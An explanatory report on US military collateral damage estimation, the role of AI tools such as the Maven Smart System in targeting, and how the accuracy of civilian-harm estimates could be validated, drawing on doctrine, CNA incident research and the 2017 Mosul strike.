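# Validating AI estimates of civilian risk in targeting and mission approval

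## How a strike is approved and where AI enters

A collateral damage estimate forecasts the harm that a military strike will do to civilians and civilian objects near its target. In the US armed forces, trained analysts produce it using a standard five-level procedure called the collateral damage methodology. Commanders use the result to decide whether a strike may go ahead and who has to approve it. Since 2017 the Pentagon has brought artificial intelligence into the work that supports the estimate. Software now picks out possible targets in satellite and drone imagery, counts people and vehicles, and compiles the files that analysts read. Validating an estimate means finding out how accurate it is, which now includes checking the accuracy of the software.

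### One planned target

US doctrine separates deliberate targeting, where staff have time to plan, from dynamic targeting, where they do not. Deliberate targeting runs on a 72- to 96-hour cycle, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*.

An intelligence analyst believes that a warehouse on the edge of a town holds rockets. The analyst's command nominates it as a target and compiles a folder with images, its location and function, and notes on anything civilian nearby. Staff then have to make a positive identification, which means judging, to a required level of certainty, that the target is what they believe it to be. Military veterans writing in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, give the standard as "reasonable certainty" that the target is a legitimate military objective. If nobody can observe the warehouse directly, the rules for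 the operation may require two forms of evidence, such as an intercepted phone call and earlier intelligence pointing to the same place. Identification can also lapse, so when a drone crew loses sight of a fighter it has been following, staff must identify that person again before anyone attacks.

The next step is target vetting, in which specialists from the national intelligence agencies review whether the intelligence behind the proposed target is accurate. The Air Force then carries out what it calls target validation, which checks the target against the law of war and the commander's objectives. Despite its name, this step does not test accuracy. Staff also compare the warehouse with the no-strike list, the command's list of protected places such as schools and hospitals. Taking a place off that list requires national-level approval. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the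 Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) drew public attention to a Pentagon manual on this stage, which contains a warning in bold type that careless target development can, in extreme cases, do strategic damage to the United States and its allies.

Weapon specialists then work out what type of munition, and how many, would have the desired effect on the warehouse. Their figures are averages over many deliveries, based on modelling, weapons tests and combat experience. The Air Force cautions that these averages do not predict what any single bomb will do.

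An analyst can finish the collateral damage estimate only now, because it depends on the weapon. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), the analyst draws a collateral hazard area around the target, within which the procedure treats the risk to civilians or civilian objects as unacceptable. The analyst then looks for homes, clinics and other civilian objects inside it. If there are any, the planners try a different munition, a different aimpoint, or a delayed fuze so that the bomb bursts inside the warehouse. If civilians are still at risk, the analyst estimates how many the strike would kill or injure.

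A military lawyer reviews the case against the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders governing when and how forces may attack. The lawyer gives advice, but the approver, the commander with authority to permit that strike, makes the decision. The estimate of civilian casualties can affect which commander has that authority. Historically, the rules of engagement set a casualty cutoff value (officially the noncombatant and civilian casualty cutoff value), the number of expected civilian casualties above which a higher authority had to approve the strike. In an example from Just Security, an estimate of two civilian deaths might send the decision from a targeting team to a one-star general.

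The term has since dropped out of US doctrine, although the same writers say that authority to approve a strike still depends on how many casualties are expected. Sarah Holewinski, as director of Human Rights Watch's Washington office, argued in Defense Daily that without a cutoff or something like it, nothing forces commanders to discuss how many civilian casualties are acceptable. The Defense Department answered that its estimation process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method.

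The estimate informs the approver and also helps determine who the approver is. An estimate that is too low misinforms the approver and may keep the strike from reaching a more senior officer who might have examined it more closely. For an evaluator, errors close to an approval threshold therefore deserve more attention than errors of the same size elsewhere.

### A strike decided in minutes

Suppose instead that a drone crew spots a rocket launcher on a truck that will be gone in 15 minutes. The Air Force says dynamic targeting differs from deliberate targeting in timing, not in substance. The six steps of dynamic targeting are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The target step includes nearly everything that took days for the warehouse: the legal check, the no-strike list, the choice of weapon, the collateral damage estimate and the approval. To finish in minutes, staff do these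 tasks at the same time.

The Air Force acknowledges that planners of short-notice strikes give less thought to fuze settings and the direction of attack, and that the nearest aircraft may be carrying a bomb poorly suited to the job. Both can raise the risk to civilians. A forward observer, an air controller on the ground or the aircrew may also make a "field" estimate, typically a spoken one, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe as a "degraded mode" of the method. The Joint Chiefs require a certified analyst in the approval chain and ask for documentation so that others can review the judgement later. A spoken estimate made under fire will still tend to leave less documentation than a folder that staff built over three days, so a study that samples only well-documented estimates will probably cover mainly the safer strikes.

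According to an article in Just Security, most of the policies for the planned procedure grew out of counter-insurgency campaigns, and many will probably be unworkable in a war against an opponent of comparable strength, when the tempo is higher and the enemy is degrading the information everyone relies on.

### The proportionality rule

The legal basis for the estimate is the rule of proportionality. It forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause death or injury to civilians, damage to civilian objects, or a combination of these, that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The wording comes from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined that treaty but is bound by the same rule under customary law. The U.S. Air Force gives the example of an armoured vehicle parked at a school. The vehicle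 is a lawful target, but the commander must still weigh the likely harm to the school and the people in it against the advantage of destroying the vehicle, and the answer should influence the choice of weapon.

The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that lawyers assess the decision on what the attacker knew or should have known at the time. The eventual death toll matters only as evidence of whether the attacker's expectation was reasonable. A rule based on outcomes would condemn a careful commander whose bomb malfunctioned and excuse a reckless one who struck a usually crowded building that happened to be empty.

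The outcome of one strike therefore does not prove its estimate good or bad. But if analysts predict no civilian deaths in a thousand strikes and civilians die in two hundred of them, luck is no longer a plausible explanation. Statisticians use the term calibration for agreement between stated probabilities or counts and what happens over many cases. Discrimination is their term for an estimate's ability to rank more dangerous strikes above less dangerous ones. Measuring either requires an outcome record for each strike, meaning the best available account of whom and what it harmed. This track record arguably matters in law too, because a force that has seen for years that its estimates were too low will find it harder to say that it could not have known.

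Even an accurate estimate of civilian harm can't settle whether a strike is proportionate, because civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit. The Just Security article calls the comparison highly subjective. It argues that civilians are protected more in practice by the duty to take precautions, which requires all feasible steps to verify the target and reduce the harm. One example it gives is sending a second drone to watch for people wandering into the area while the first guides the weapon. Precautions also depend on the estimate, since planners can only reduce a danger that somebody has noticed.

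### Three questions to keep apart

The Joint Chiefs of Staff boil their method down to five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon? Could a different weapon or method spare them? If not, how many casualties will there be? Is that excessive, and does the decision need to go higher? As a guide for a commander this is sensible. For someone testing accuracy it mixes matters of fact with a choice of tactics and a legal judgement. The factual part comes down to three questions:

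1. Is the target what it is said to be?
2. Who is nearby?
3. What would the weapon do to them?

Different people answer these questions from different evidence. The collateral damage analyst confirms that someone else has identified the target, and stops if no one has. An estimate can therefore be right about every house around the warehouse and still be worthless because the warehouse is a food depot. The Joint Chiefs report in a footnote that, according to feedback from operations, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target. A validation exercise that covered only blast and fragments would miss this most common cause of collateral damage.

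Analysts estimate who is nearby, and when, from population data and pattern of life, which is the observed habits of people at a place. The method leaves out passing cars and pedestrians whose presence nobody can predict with reasonable certainty. Analysts estimate the weapon's effects from engineering models and weapons tests, and an evaluator can at least repeat the tests.

A single casualty figure can hide errors in the estimates behind it. Say an analyst expects ten people in a building and expects half of them to die, but only five people are there and all five die. The forecast of five deaths is exactly right, even though the headcount was twice the true number and the expected death rate was half the true rate. At the next building, the errors may not cancel out.

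### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, is the US military's main AI-supported software for intelligence and targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to apply computer vision to drone footage. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute.

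In 2024, Maven drew on 179 data feeds at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. They included drone video, radar and signals intelligence, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown considerably since. Computer-vision models search the imagery and put a yellow box around each object they classify as a possible target. Analysts are responsible for reviewing those labels. On the same screen, an operator then selects a detected target, compares the available aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

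Language models are the newest layer. Maven Threads lets users run analyses on documents they upload, and Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants. Anthropic's model Claude powered these functions until a contract dispute in 2026 led the Pentagon to turn to other suppliers. It is uncertain how close Claude came to choosing targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes it as a sophisticated interface that helps to coordinate other modules and does not recommend targets. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can use the combined system to list targets and rank them by strategic importance. Both accounts may be true, since Klare describes the combined system rather than Claude alone. An evaluator would need to know which component produced the ranking and to repeat the tests whenever the supplier changed.

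In the first 24 hours of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help, which CSIS puts at ten times what was possible before the system. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 US strikes. The system had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS infers about 80,000 a year later from Palantir's statement that the number doubles every six months. In army exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people performed as well as one of more than 2,000 had during the invasion of Iraq.

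These measures all track speed and volume, not error. CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up decisions without losing analytical rigour, but its evidence concerns output. Defense One instead sees the opening of the Iran war as a sign that targets now move through the process faster than people can verify them. Pentagon policy still requires a human to select every target, but that person may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment calls the time operators have to review each package "exceedingly small".

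### Which outputs bear on civilians

Five kinds of AI output could change an estimate of civilian risk. The public evidence that Maven's users have them is uneven.

| Output | Question it bears on | Public evidence for Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Detections and counts of people | Who is nearby | In use: CSIS reports that software can largely automate counting people in an image |
| Labels for a building's function | What the target is; who is nearby | Partial: Klare describes target lists sorted by type, such as radar station, without giving the origin of the label |
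| Alerts that a building or its use has changed | What the target is; who is nearby | None in these accounts; a proposal |
| Estimates of how many people are inside | Who is nearby | None in these accounts; a proposal |
| Written summaries | All three | Tools in use; their place in approval files is not public |

Even the best-documented row needs careful interpretation. Counting the people visible in an image is different from estimating how many are inside a building. A detector can also become less accurate because of distribution shift, which occurs when the conditions in which a model is used differ from those it was built or tested on. For example, a good score on desert footage is weak evidence of how well a detector will work in a dense town.

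The gaps in the table matter more. An alert that a building's use had changed might have helped at Minab, where US forces struck a school that had once been part of a military base. CSIS says that Maven's interface shows information about civilian populations, but not where it comes from or how current it is. Palantir's list of six baseline capabilities includes neither change alerts nor occupancy estimates, though the list is not exhaustive and classified features may well exist. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them".

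The weapon's effects are still estimated mostly by older software. According to the U.S. Air Force, joint forces must use a separate program, the Digital Precision Strike Suite Collateral Damage Estimation tool, for conventional weapons. Any information from Maven about a building or the people near it still has to go through that formal estimate.

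## How the formal collateral damage estimate is made

The most recent public version of the US procedure is CJCSI 3160.01B, an instruction that the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in December 2015. The Pentagon restricts later versions, and Defense Daily described the next one, 3160.01C, as classified. Details may have changed since 2015, but the basic design dates to at least 2009, when the Joint Chiefs issued an instruction that also had five levels and a hazard radius for each weapon.

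### Five levels, low or high

The Joint Chiefs' five questions correspond only loosely to their five levels. At level 1, the analyst answers the first two questions by confirming that someone has identified the target and checking for civilians or protected objects within range. Levels 2, 3 and 4 all address the third question, whether a different weapon or method would avoid harming those civilians or objects. Level 5 covers the last two questions, how many casualties to expect and whether a higher command must make the decision.

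At each of the first four levels, the analyst draws a collateral hazard area around the target and looks for "collateral objects", meaning anything civilian or protected that the weapon might harm. These include houses, hospitals, tents, cemeteries and power lines. If the area contains none, the result is "low" and the analyst stops. The method then supports the strike under that level's restrictions. If the area does contain one, the result is "high", which at these levels means only that the analyst goes on to the next level, where the area is usually smaller and the restrictions on the weapon are tighter.

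For a guided bomb, the levels run as follows.

| Level | Weapon the analyst considers | Main hazard behind the radius | Restrictions after a "low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional US weapon | Fragments hitting people | None |
| 2 | Any guided munition of a general type | Fragments hitting people | Guided munitions only |
| 3 | A particular warhead | Fragments, or debris if the warhead bursts underground or inside the target | That warhead or one with a smaller radius, sometimes with a delayed fuze |
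| 4 | A particular warhead, normally bursting underground or inside the target | Blast damage to nearby buildings | That warhead or one with a smaller radius, normally with a delayed fuze |
| 5 | The weapon from the earlier levels | Same hazards, now with a casualty count | As before, and sometimes a time of day |

The Joint Chiefs call level 1 the most important and complex step. It includes checks for chemical plumes, flooding and other wide-area hazards, and for "dual-use" targets, which serve civilians as well as the military or have civilians working there. The analyst must also search the imagery for civilian objects that are not on the no-strike list. Even a small building counts unless it is clearly uninhabitable, like an animal pen or a house with no roof.

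In 2009 the Joint Chiefs told commands to use images no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if nothing suggested that the area had changed. Under the 2015 text, an analyst who has nothing newer than 90 days must present the additional risk to the commander. A recent image helps reveal new construction, but it may show much less about whether people have changed how they use an old building.

Suppose the rocket warehouse from the earlier example has a block of flats beside it. The flats will almost certainly fall inside the level 1 area, because the analyst draws that area for the most far-reaching weapons in the inventory. They may still be inside at level 2. At level 3 the planners can pick a smaller warhead, or one that bursts inside the warehouse so that the walls absorb its fragments. If the flats are still too close, at level 4 the analyst considers how well the block of flats would withstand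 the blast.

Level 4 concerns people inside buildings, so if an outdoor market is within the level 3 area, the case goes to level 5 whatever the level 4 result.

Restrictions such as a delayed fuze or a shifted aimpoint may leave the target standing, so the analyst has to work with the weapon specialists to make sure the strike would still succeed. Some precautions also reduce one danger but increase another. For example, setting a shell to burst in the air reduces blast damage to buildings but spreads fragments more effectively over anyone outside.

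### The radius and its error term

The size of the hazard area depends on the collateral effects radius, which combines the distance at which the warhead is dangerous with an allowance for the weapon missing its aim point. The Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness, a Pentagon body, calculates the radii and publishes them in restricted tables.

The allowance has two parts. Delivery error (CE90) is the radius of a circle around the aimpoint in which 90 percent of the munitions should land. Target location error (TLE90) is the equivalent figure for the coordinates: 90 percent of the time, the target's true position lies within that distance of the recorded one. The total error (TE90) is their root sum square:

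TE90 = √(CE90² + TLE90²)

If, for example, the delivery error were 6 metres and the location error 8 metres, the total error would be √(36 + 64), or 10 metres. Halving the delivery error to 3 metres would reduce the total only to about 8.5 metres. The larger error accounts for most of the total, so better guidance does little to make up for poor coordinates. Software that supplies coordinates would affect the location error.

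By definition, about one weapon in ten will land outside the allowance even if both figures are right. Location error also doesn't include mistakes about what the target is, so a bomb that hits the exact centre of a misidentified building has a total error of zero.

To be cautious, the people who compile the tables assume that each guided warhead has the least accurate guidance system it might be used with, and they round the radii up.

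The analyst draws the hazard area by measuring the radius outwards from the aimpoint or from the outline of the whole target. Measuring from the outline gives a larger area and is useful before anyone has chosen aimpoints. For a moving vehicle, the analyst can instead draw circles of that radius around the houses along its likely route. The estimate stays low if the vehicle will be outside every circle when the weapon goes off. The analyst therefore has to predict where the vehicle will be after the weapon's time of flight, which the Joint Chiefs acknowledge makes moving targets riskier.

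### How much risk counts as low

The radius also depends on how much risk the Pentagon will accept. At levels 1 to 3, the threshold is a less than 10 percent probability of serious wounds for a person standing unprotected on open rolling terrain in a summer-weight uniform.

A "low" result therefore does not mean no risk. If 20 people stood just outside the hazard area, each with a 5 percent chance of a serious wound, on average one would be seriously wounded, yet the analyst would record "low" and produce no casualty figure. The real risk at the edge will often be well below 10 percent because the radius includes the error allowance, but it isn't zero. *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a set of Joint Staff briefing slides, omits this distinction on a slide that lists "NO" for casualties at levels 1 to 4 and "YES" at level 5. An evaluator scoring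 the "low" results has to decide first what forecast they represent, and a small unstated probability is closer to the method than zero.

At level 4 the measure changes from wounds to structural damage. The Joint Chiefs assume that civilians are indoors, where walls give them some protection from fragments and the main danger is the building collapsing on them. The 2015 instruction gives two versions of the threshold for blast damage. The main text has "less than 1 percent fractional structural damage", while the appendices have a less than 1 percent *probability* of fractional structural damage. Inspectors could test the first version by measuring the damage to one building, but they would need records of many strikes to test the second.

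A bigger gap in the science concerned debris thrown out by the blast. The Joint Chiefs wrote in 2015 that nobody had characterised its effects, although operations had shown it to be a significant hazard to civilians. So level 4 had a strict-sounding threshold for blast but no measure of injury from debris.

Testing has since begun to fill that gap. NSWCDD (2021), a US Navy weapons centre, described a test in which engineers set off a 500-pound bomb in the soil beneath a 2,500-square-foot concrete-block structure. It was one of eight such tests since July 2020. The work continued in fiscal year 2025, according to *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program*, a report from DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office. Engineers have measured building debris, craters, flying soil, ground shock and blast pressure, and used the data to improve the models behind the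 estimation software.

The threshold for acceptable risk to civilians is a policy choice, so no test can settle where it ought to be. *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), published by CICDE, the French forces' doctrine centre, assigns that choice to the Defence Staff and gives a 0.1, 1 or 10 percent probability of death as examples.

### Counting casualties at level 5

A case reaches level 5 when the earlier levels cannot produce an estimate of "low". Some cases go to level 5 regardless, including dual-use targets and those where the enemy is holding people as human shields. The analyst estimates a number of casualties only at this level.

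The analyst fills in one line of a worksheet for each building or outdoor place that the weapon would affect:

Casualty estimate = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

- **Affected area** is length times width times number of floors, multiplied by the fraction of the place inside the hazard radius. The analyst estimates that percentage to the nearest 5 percent.
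- **Population density** is the number of people per 1,000 square feet. It comes from a regional table with a row for each type of place, such as a school, a restaurant or a village house, and separate columns for day, night and special events such as religious holidays.
- **Casualty factor** is the share of those people whom the analyst expects to become casualties. It has only two possible values, 1.0 and 0.25.

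For a building, the factor depends on distance. The analyst splits the hazard radius in half, making an inner and an outer ring. The factor is 1.0 if any part of the building reaches the inner ring and 0.25 if the building touches only the outer ring. Outdoor places always get 1.0. The Joint Staff's slides give the example of a strike on a bridge near a football stadium, a restaurant and a garage. The stadium gets 1.0 because it is outdoors, and the two buildings get different factors because one is closer to the bridge.

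The analyst adds up the lines, adds any human shields and any casualties that specialist agencies expect from toxic releases or flooding, and then rounds up to a whole number. At least in the 2009 slides, "casualties" includes the injured as well as the dead, so comparing the estimate with a count of deaths alone would make it look too high.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the block of flats beside the warehouse measures 100 by 50 feet and has four floors, for a total of 20,000 square feet. Half of the block lies within the hazard radius, so the affected area is 10,000 square feet. That area is entirely in the outer ring, so the casualty factor is 0.25. The table gives two people per 1,000 square feet by day and four at night.

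- Day: 10 × 2 × 0.25 = 5 casualties
- Night: 10 × 4 × 0.25 = 10 casualties

Now suppose that the true densities are twice those in the table, perhaps because displaced relatives have moved in.

| Case | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Original densities | 5 | 10 |
| Densities doubled | 10 | 20 |
| Original densities, but the block reaches the inner ring | 20 | 40 |

The formula only multiplies, so doubling the population density doubles the casualty estimate, and any error in the density produces a proportional error in the estimate. An error in an AI system's headcount would have the same effect if an analyst used the headcount in place of the table value. The Joint Chiefs allow analysts to replace table values with better local information, including pattern of life, but the refined estimate is valid only while staff maintain that information and the identification of the target.

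In the last row of the table, moving the aimpoint a metre or so could bring one corner of the block into the inner ring and multiply the estimate by four, although the physical danger would hardly change. The two casualty factors make the worksheet quick to use, but they only crudely describe how blast injures people. At level 4 the radius depends on the type of building, but the factor in the outer ring is 0.25 whether the building is reinforced concrete or mud brick.

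Shielding can have an even larger effect. If the analyst judges that a wall or another building would protect the flats, the analyst removes them from the worksheet. The Joint Chiefs allow analysts to make this judgement with approved software or by hand.

The worksheet has a line for the target building only if it is dual-use. The analyst then assumes that everyone inside the affected part is a civilian casualty, unless intelligence gives a more specific picture. If staff have classified the building as purely military, the calculation leaves out its occupants, except for any known human shields. A wrong label can therefore remove every civilian in the building from the estimate, however good the population data and the blast model are. This is probably the most dangerous error that software that helps classify buildings could introduce.

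### From a number to an approver

The analyst next compares the estimate with the operation's casualty cutoff value, a term that US doctrine dropped in 2018. If the cutoff is 8, the night estimate of 10 under the original densities exceeds it, but the day estimate of 5 does not. The result is "5 Low" with the restriction "Day attack only".

With the doubled densities, both figures exceed the cutoff, so changing the time of the strike cannot bring the estimate below it. The target becomes "5-High". Level 5 is the only level at which the final result can be "high". Under the 2015 instruction, the Secretary of Defense or the President must approve a strike on a 5-High target, unless orders have delegated that authority.

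At level 1, "low" means that nothing civilian is in range of almost any weapon, but by level 5 it can mean that the analyst expects five people to be killed or injured and that the rules for this operation allow a lower-ranking officer to accept that risk. The same strike could be "low" in one campaign and "high" in another. Anyone collecting old estimates for a study should record the numbers, the level and the cutoff in force, because the label alone is a poor guide to the danger.

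Small judgements can also decide who approves a strike. In the example, the analyst estimated that half of the block was inside the radius. If the analyst had estimated 40 percent, the night figure would have been 8 instead of 10, and the strike would have been "low" at any hour. This matters even if everyone acts in good faith. An auditor could look for an unusual number of estimates at or just below the cutoff, then ask a second analyst to redo them without knowing the cutoff.

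### What the method leaves out

The Joint Chiefs list several things that the estimate does not cover. Each can harm civilians even if the analyst has followed every step correctly.

Unpredictable passers-by, mentioned earlier, are one of them. Predictable crowds are different: the analyst should account for rush-hour traffic or a parade.

The method also assumes that weapons work as designed. It makes no allowance for a failed guidance system, an unknown delivery error or a pilot who changes the planned tactics. The total error term covers only the normal scatter of a working weapon.

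The estimate also leaves out secondary explosions, which is a problem because ammunition stores are obvious targets. If the warehouse does hold rockets, the bomb may set them off, and the Joint Chiefs say that nobody can consistently measure or predict the result. They tell commanders to keep the additional risk in mind but offer no way to quantify it.

On 17 March 2017, a US strike in west Mosul targeted two snipers on the second floor of a building. According to Defense Daily's summary of the Pentagon's investigation, the bomb set off explosives that the Islamic State group had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. Even a perfect estimate of the bomb's own effects would not have included that second blast. The omission was only part of the failure, because the approver also did not know that the building was full of people.

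Terrain can also cause an underestimate. The published radii assume rolling ground and soft soil, and the hazard can reach significantly further on flat, open ground.

Some strikes need no formal estimate. The Joint Chiefs exempt direct-fire weapons such as tank guns, machine guns, helicopter rockets and aircraft cannon up to 105 millimetres, reasoning that the danger comes from where the rounds scatter rather than from the explosive effect of each one. The method also does not limit a commander's right of self-defence, including when troops are in contact with the enemy. A study of formal estimates would therefore miss many attacks in close combat.

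### Field estimates

Certified analysts make formal estimates in an operations centre. The Joint Chiefs use the phrase "degraded mode" for estimates made in the field. The person in the field should still use the standard concepts and tables, but normally has no authority to use level 4, which requires working out what nearby buildings are made of. The Joint Chiefs describe that work as slow and heavily dependent on intelligence.

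The added risk in a field estimate comes more from limits on what the person can see and check in a few minutes than from the loss of level 4. Losing level 4 does not by itself make the estimate too low, and someone restricted to the wider radii of the earlier levels may even be more cautious. At Mosul, the planners made no estimate, even an informal one, just before the strike. Brigadier General John Richardson, who approved the strike, told investigators that the snipers were an immediate threat to Iraqi troops within 65 metres of the building, and that pattern of life had indicated a low probability of civilians inside.

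Certified analysts have more training. They must score at least 80 percent on each of two exams, one on applying the method and one on policy, and then make accurate estimates under supervision before they work alone. They must recertify after 12 months without practice. "Accurate" here seems to mean that the analyst applied the procedure correctly, so an analyst could pass every exam without anyone comparing their estimates with the actual effects of strikes.

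### Not ground truth

The Joint Chiefs warn analysts and commanders not to treat the values from their method as "ground truth, an exact science, or flawless data". They also say nobody should present a level 5 estimate as a precise casualty count. Commanders must hear about the assumptions, errors and uncertainties that come with any precautions the planners have relied on.

The collateral damage worksheet ends in one whole-number casualty estimate for day and another for night, with no range around either. An approver who sees "5" cannot tell whether the analyst would have been surprised by 15. The Joint Chiefs do not ask for a probability distribution, so an evaluator can compare the average estimate with the average outcome but cannot check the analyst's uncertainty.

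They also describe the method as producing a "conservative" picture of the risk. This has real support, since the table makers round radii up and assume poor guidance, and the population tables use standard maximum densities. But the analyst leaves out passers-by, malfunctions and secondary explosions, each of which would raise the estimate. The instruction doesn't show which set of errors is larger. The answer probably varies with the type of strike. The method could overestimate the harm from a bomb on an isolated compound and badly underestimate it for an arms store in a crowded street. Only outcome records could show this, and a 2018 study quoted by Defense Daily found that nobody had ever calibrated the formal process against real-world data.

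### The DCiDE software

Joint forces must use a program called DCiDE to estimate collateral damage from conventional weapons. DCiDE is part of a larger program, the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine, which staff also use to locate the target, choose the weapon and produce the graphics for the approver. DOT&E reports that developers updated DCiDE in fiscal year 2025 to match version 3160.01E of the instruction, which is not public.

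US Central Command told Defense Daily that tools such as DCiDE need direct input from trained analysts, and that the estimation method is neither an algorithm nor a computer program. The Joint Chiefs warn that automated tools depend on accurate locations for the places on the no-strike list, and that coordinates from some coarser kinds of imagery are not accurate enough.

Because the same method can be done by hand on paper, testers could give DCiDE and a careful analyst the same cases and compare the answers. Agreement would show that the programmers had implemented the procedure correctly, but not that the procedure predicts casualties. The weapons tests support only part of that prediction, because they measure what an explosion does to a structure, not how often analysts are right about who is inside.

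The wider family of weapons-effects tools has more than 18,000 user accounts, and DOT&E says the tools supported over 500 strike packages in fiscal year 2025. These figures measure use rather than effectiveness. Defense Daily reported in early 2021 that the Pentagon had released no information about whether DCiDE helps reduce civilian casualties. Asked about this, Larry Lewis, who co-wrote the 2018 study, said "we don't really have an answer."

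## Finding out why past estimates were wrong

*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) gives a fuller answer to the related question of what goes wrong when military operations harm civilians. It uses about 2,000 such incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to identify how the harm came about. The incidents were studied by researchers at CNA, the nonprofit organisation that runs the US Navy's Center for Naval Analyses.

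### The wrong target, or the wrong picture of who is nearby

CNA divides the incidents into misidentification, in which forces attack civilians they mistake for a military target, and collateral damage, in which an attack on a genuine military target also harms civilians nearby.

Some misidentifications begin with a misperception, when someone mistakes civilians for fighters because of how they look or behave. Others begin with a misassociation, when someone attaches sound information about a real target to the wrong people. For instance, a drone crew might follow a fighter's car into traffic and then mistakenly follow a similar car with a family in it.

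Approvers sometimes expect and accept collateral damage, but in most of the cases CNA reviewed, nobody had anticipated it. Either civilians were present whom nobody knew about, or the weapon had unplanned effects. The analyst may have missed civilians who were there all along, or they may have arrived after the estimate, sometimes only moments before impact. Unplanned effects include a bomb that misses, a bomb that hits but damages more than it should, and a secondary explosion.

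CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* (2023 update) splits these causes into 12 pathways and finds at least one in every incident. *Mistakes in War* (2024), a legal study, uses very similar headings for errors in the US counterterrorism campaign, which suggests that the categories are not just one team's way of sorting cases.

In Afghanistan, about half of the civilian harm incidents came from misidentification. Commanders had assumed that nearly all of them were collateral damage, and their efforts to reduce the harm between 2006 and 2008 failed. After CNA analysed the incidents in 2009, the international force changed its rules for air strikes and checkpoints, and civilian harm fell by 20 percent within a year. Other changes in the war may have contributed to this decline. But harm per operation also fell where CNA could measure it, so the decline was not due only to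 fewer operations.

The footnote in the Joint Chiefs' 2015 instruction, mentioned earlier, attributes *most* incidents to misidentification, a larger share than CNA's "about half", but it gives no figure and uses "collateral damage" more broadly than CNA does. CNA's estimate covers only Afghanistan and includes shootings at checkpoints as well as air strikes. Neither source gives the share for planned air strikes alone. CNA also studied only operations that had harmed civilians, so its incidents show how judgements fail but not how often they do.

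Even so, misidentification is common enough to limit what a better casualty model can achieve. If half of 100 incidents were misidentifications, a model that perfectly predicted who was near each target and what the weapon would do to them might prevent the other 50, but not the 50 in which the "target" was a group of civilians. Lewis and Ilachinski similarly point out that precision-guided weapons do not protect civilians whom the attacker has mistaken for the enemy.

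### Mosul, March 2017

The main public source on the al-Jadida strike, described earlier, is the *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident* (2017) by Isler, the US Air Force brigadier general who led the inquiry. The coalition used a single 500-pound guided bomb against two Islamic State snipers. The house collapsed, killing 101 civilians sheltering on the lower floors and four more next door. According to CENTCOM's *CJTF-OIR Completes Airstrike Investigation* (2017), another 36 people reportedly connected to the house remained unaccounted for.

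The approver believed no civilians were in the house. Iraqi soldiers had watched the house and the surrounding area for three days and had seen none. Coalition surveillance had shown Islamic State fighters forcing families out of their homes in the district. The strike staff also looked at historical reports of where civilians lived.

The evicted families had accepted an invitation from a well-known neighbour to shelter in his home, and nobody on the coalition or Iraqi side saw them go in. Isler puts the number inside at 101 to 137.

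The approver also wrongly expected the effects of the bomb, which held 192 pounds of explosive, to stay on the second floor. Engineers later calculated that the bomb alone should have damaged no more than 16 to 20 percent of the building. But Islamic State had stored explosives at the back of the same floor. A conservative estimate puts their explosive weight at more than 768 pounds, at least four times the bomb's. The physical evidence for the stored explosives is fairly strong. Investigators found residues of explosives that the bomb did not contain, and the crater was at the rear of the house although the bomb had come in at the front.

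Without the hidden explosives, the bomb would have wrecked part of the floor above more than 100 people. Some might have died, but Isler attributes the vast majority of the deaths to the second blast. If the families had not been there, the second blast would have killed the snipers and the four neighbours. Overlooking the families was probably the more important error for the decision, since an approver who knew about them would have had good reason to call off the strike regardless of what was stored upstairs.

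Surveillance from outside the building was the input that failed. Staff treated the absence of sightings as strong evidence that no civilians were inside, when it was only weak evidence. The evictions should have prompted staff to ask where the families had gone. Some residents knew, including the next-door neighbour, who told investigators that Islamic State fighters had warned him to get his own family out by that morning. Staff may have been unable to reach anyone like him across a front line, but they could have checked how often "no civilians observed" had been wrong for other houses in the campaign. Lewis and Ilachinski describe confirmed cases of families hiding in buildings amid heavy fighting, and warn against assuming that civilians will flee.

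Isler concluded that the approver "could not have predicted" either the civilians' presence or the combined effect of the explosives. Airwars (2023), a group that tracks civilian casualties, criticises the US military's tendency to treat secondary explosions as unfortunate but unpredictable, even in crowded areas. It cites a strike in a densely populated part of Mosul two months earlier, which killed at least 15 civilians through what the military called "unexpected collateral damage". Coalition bombs also caused a secondary explosion in June 2015, when they hit an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija. The explosion destroyed 136 buildings, according to a declassified US inquiry, *CIVCAS at Al Hawijah ISIL VBIED Factory* (2015). Airwars puts the deaths at 70 or more.

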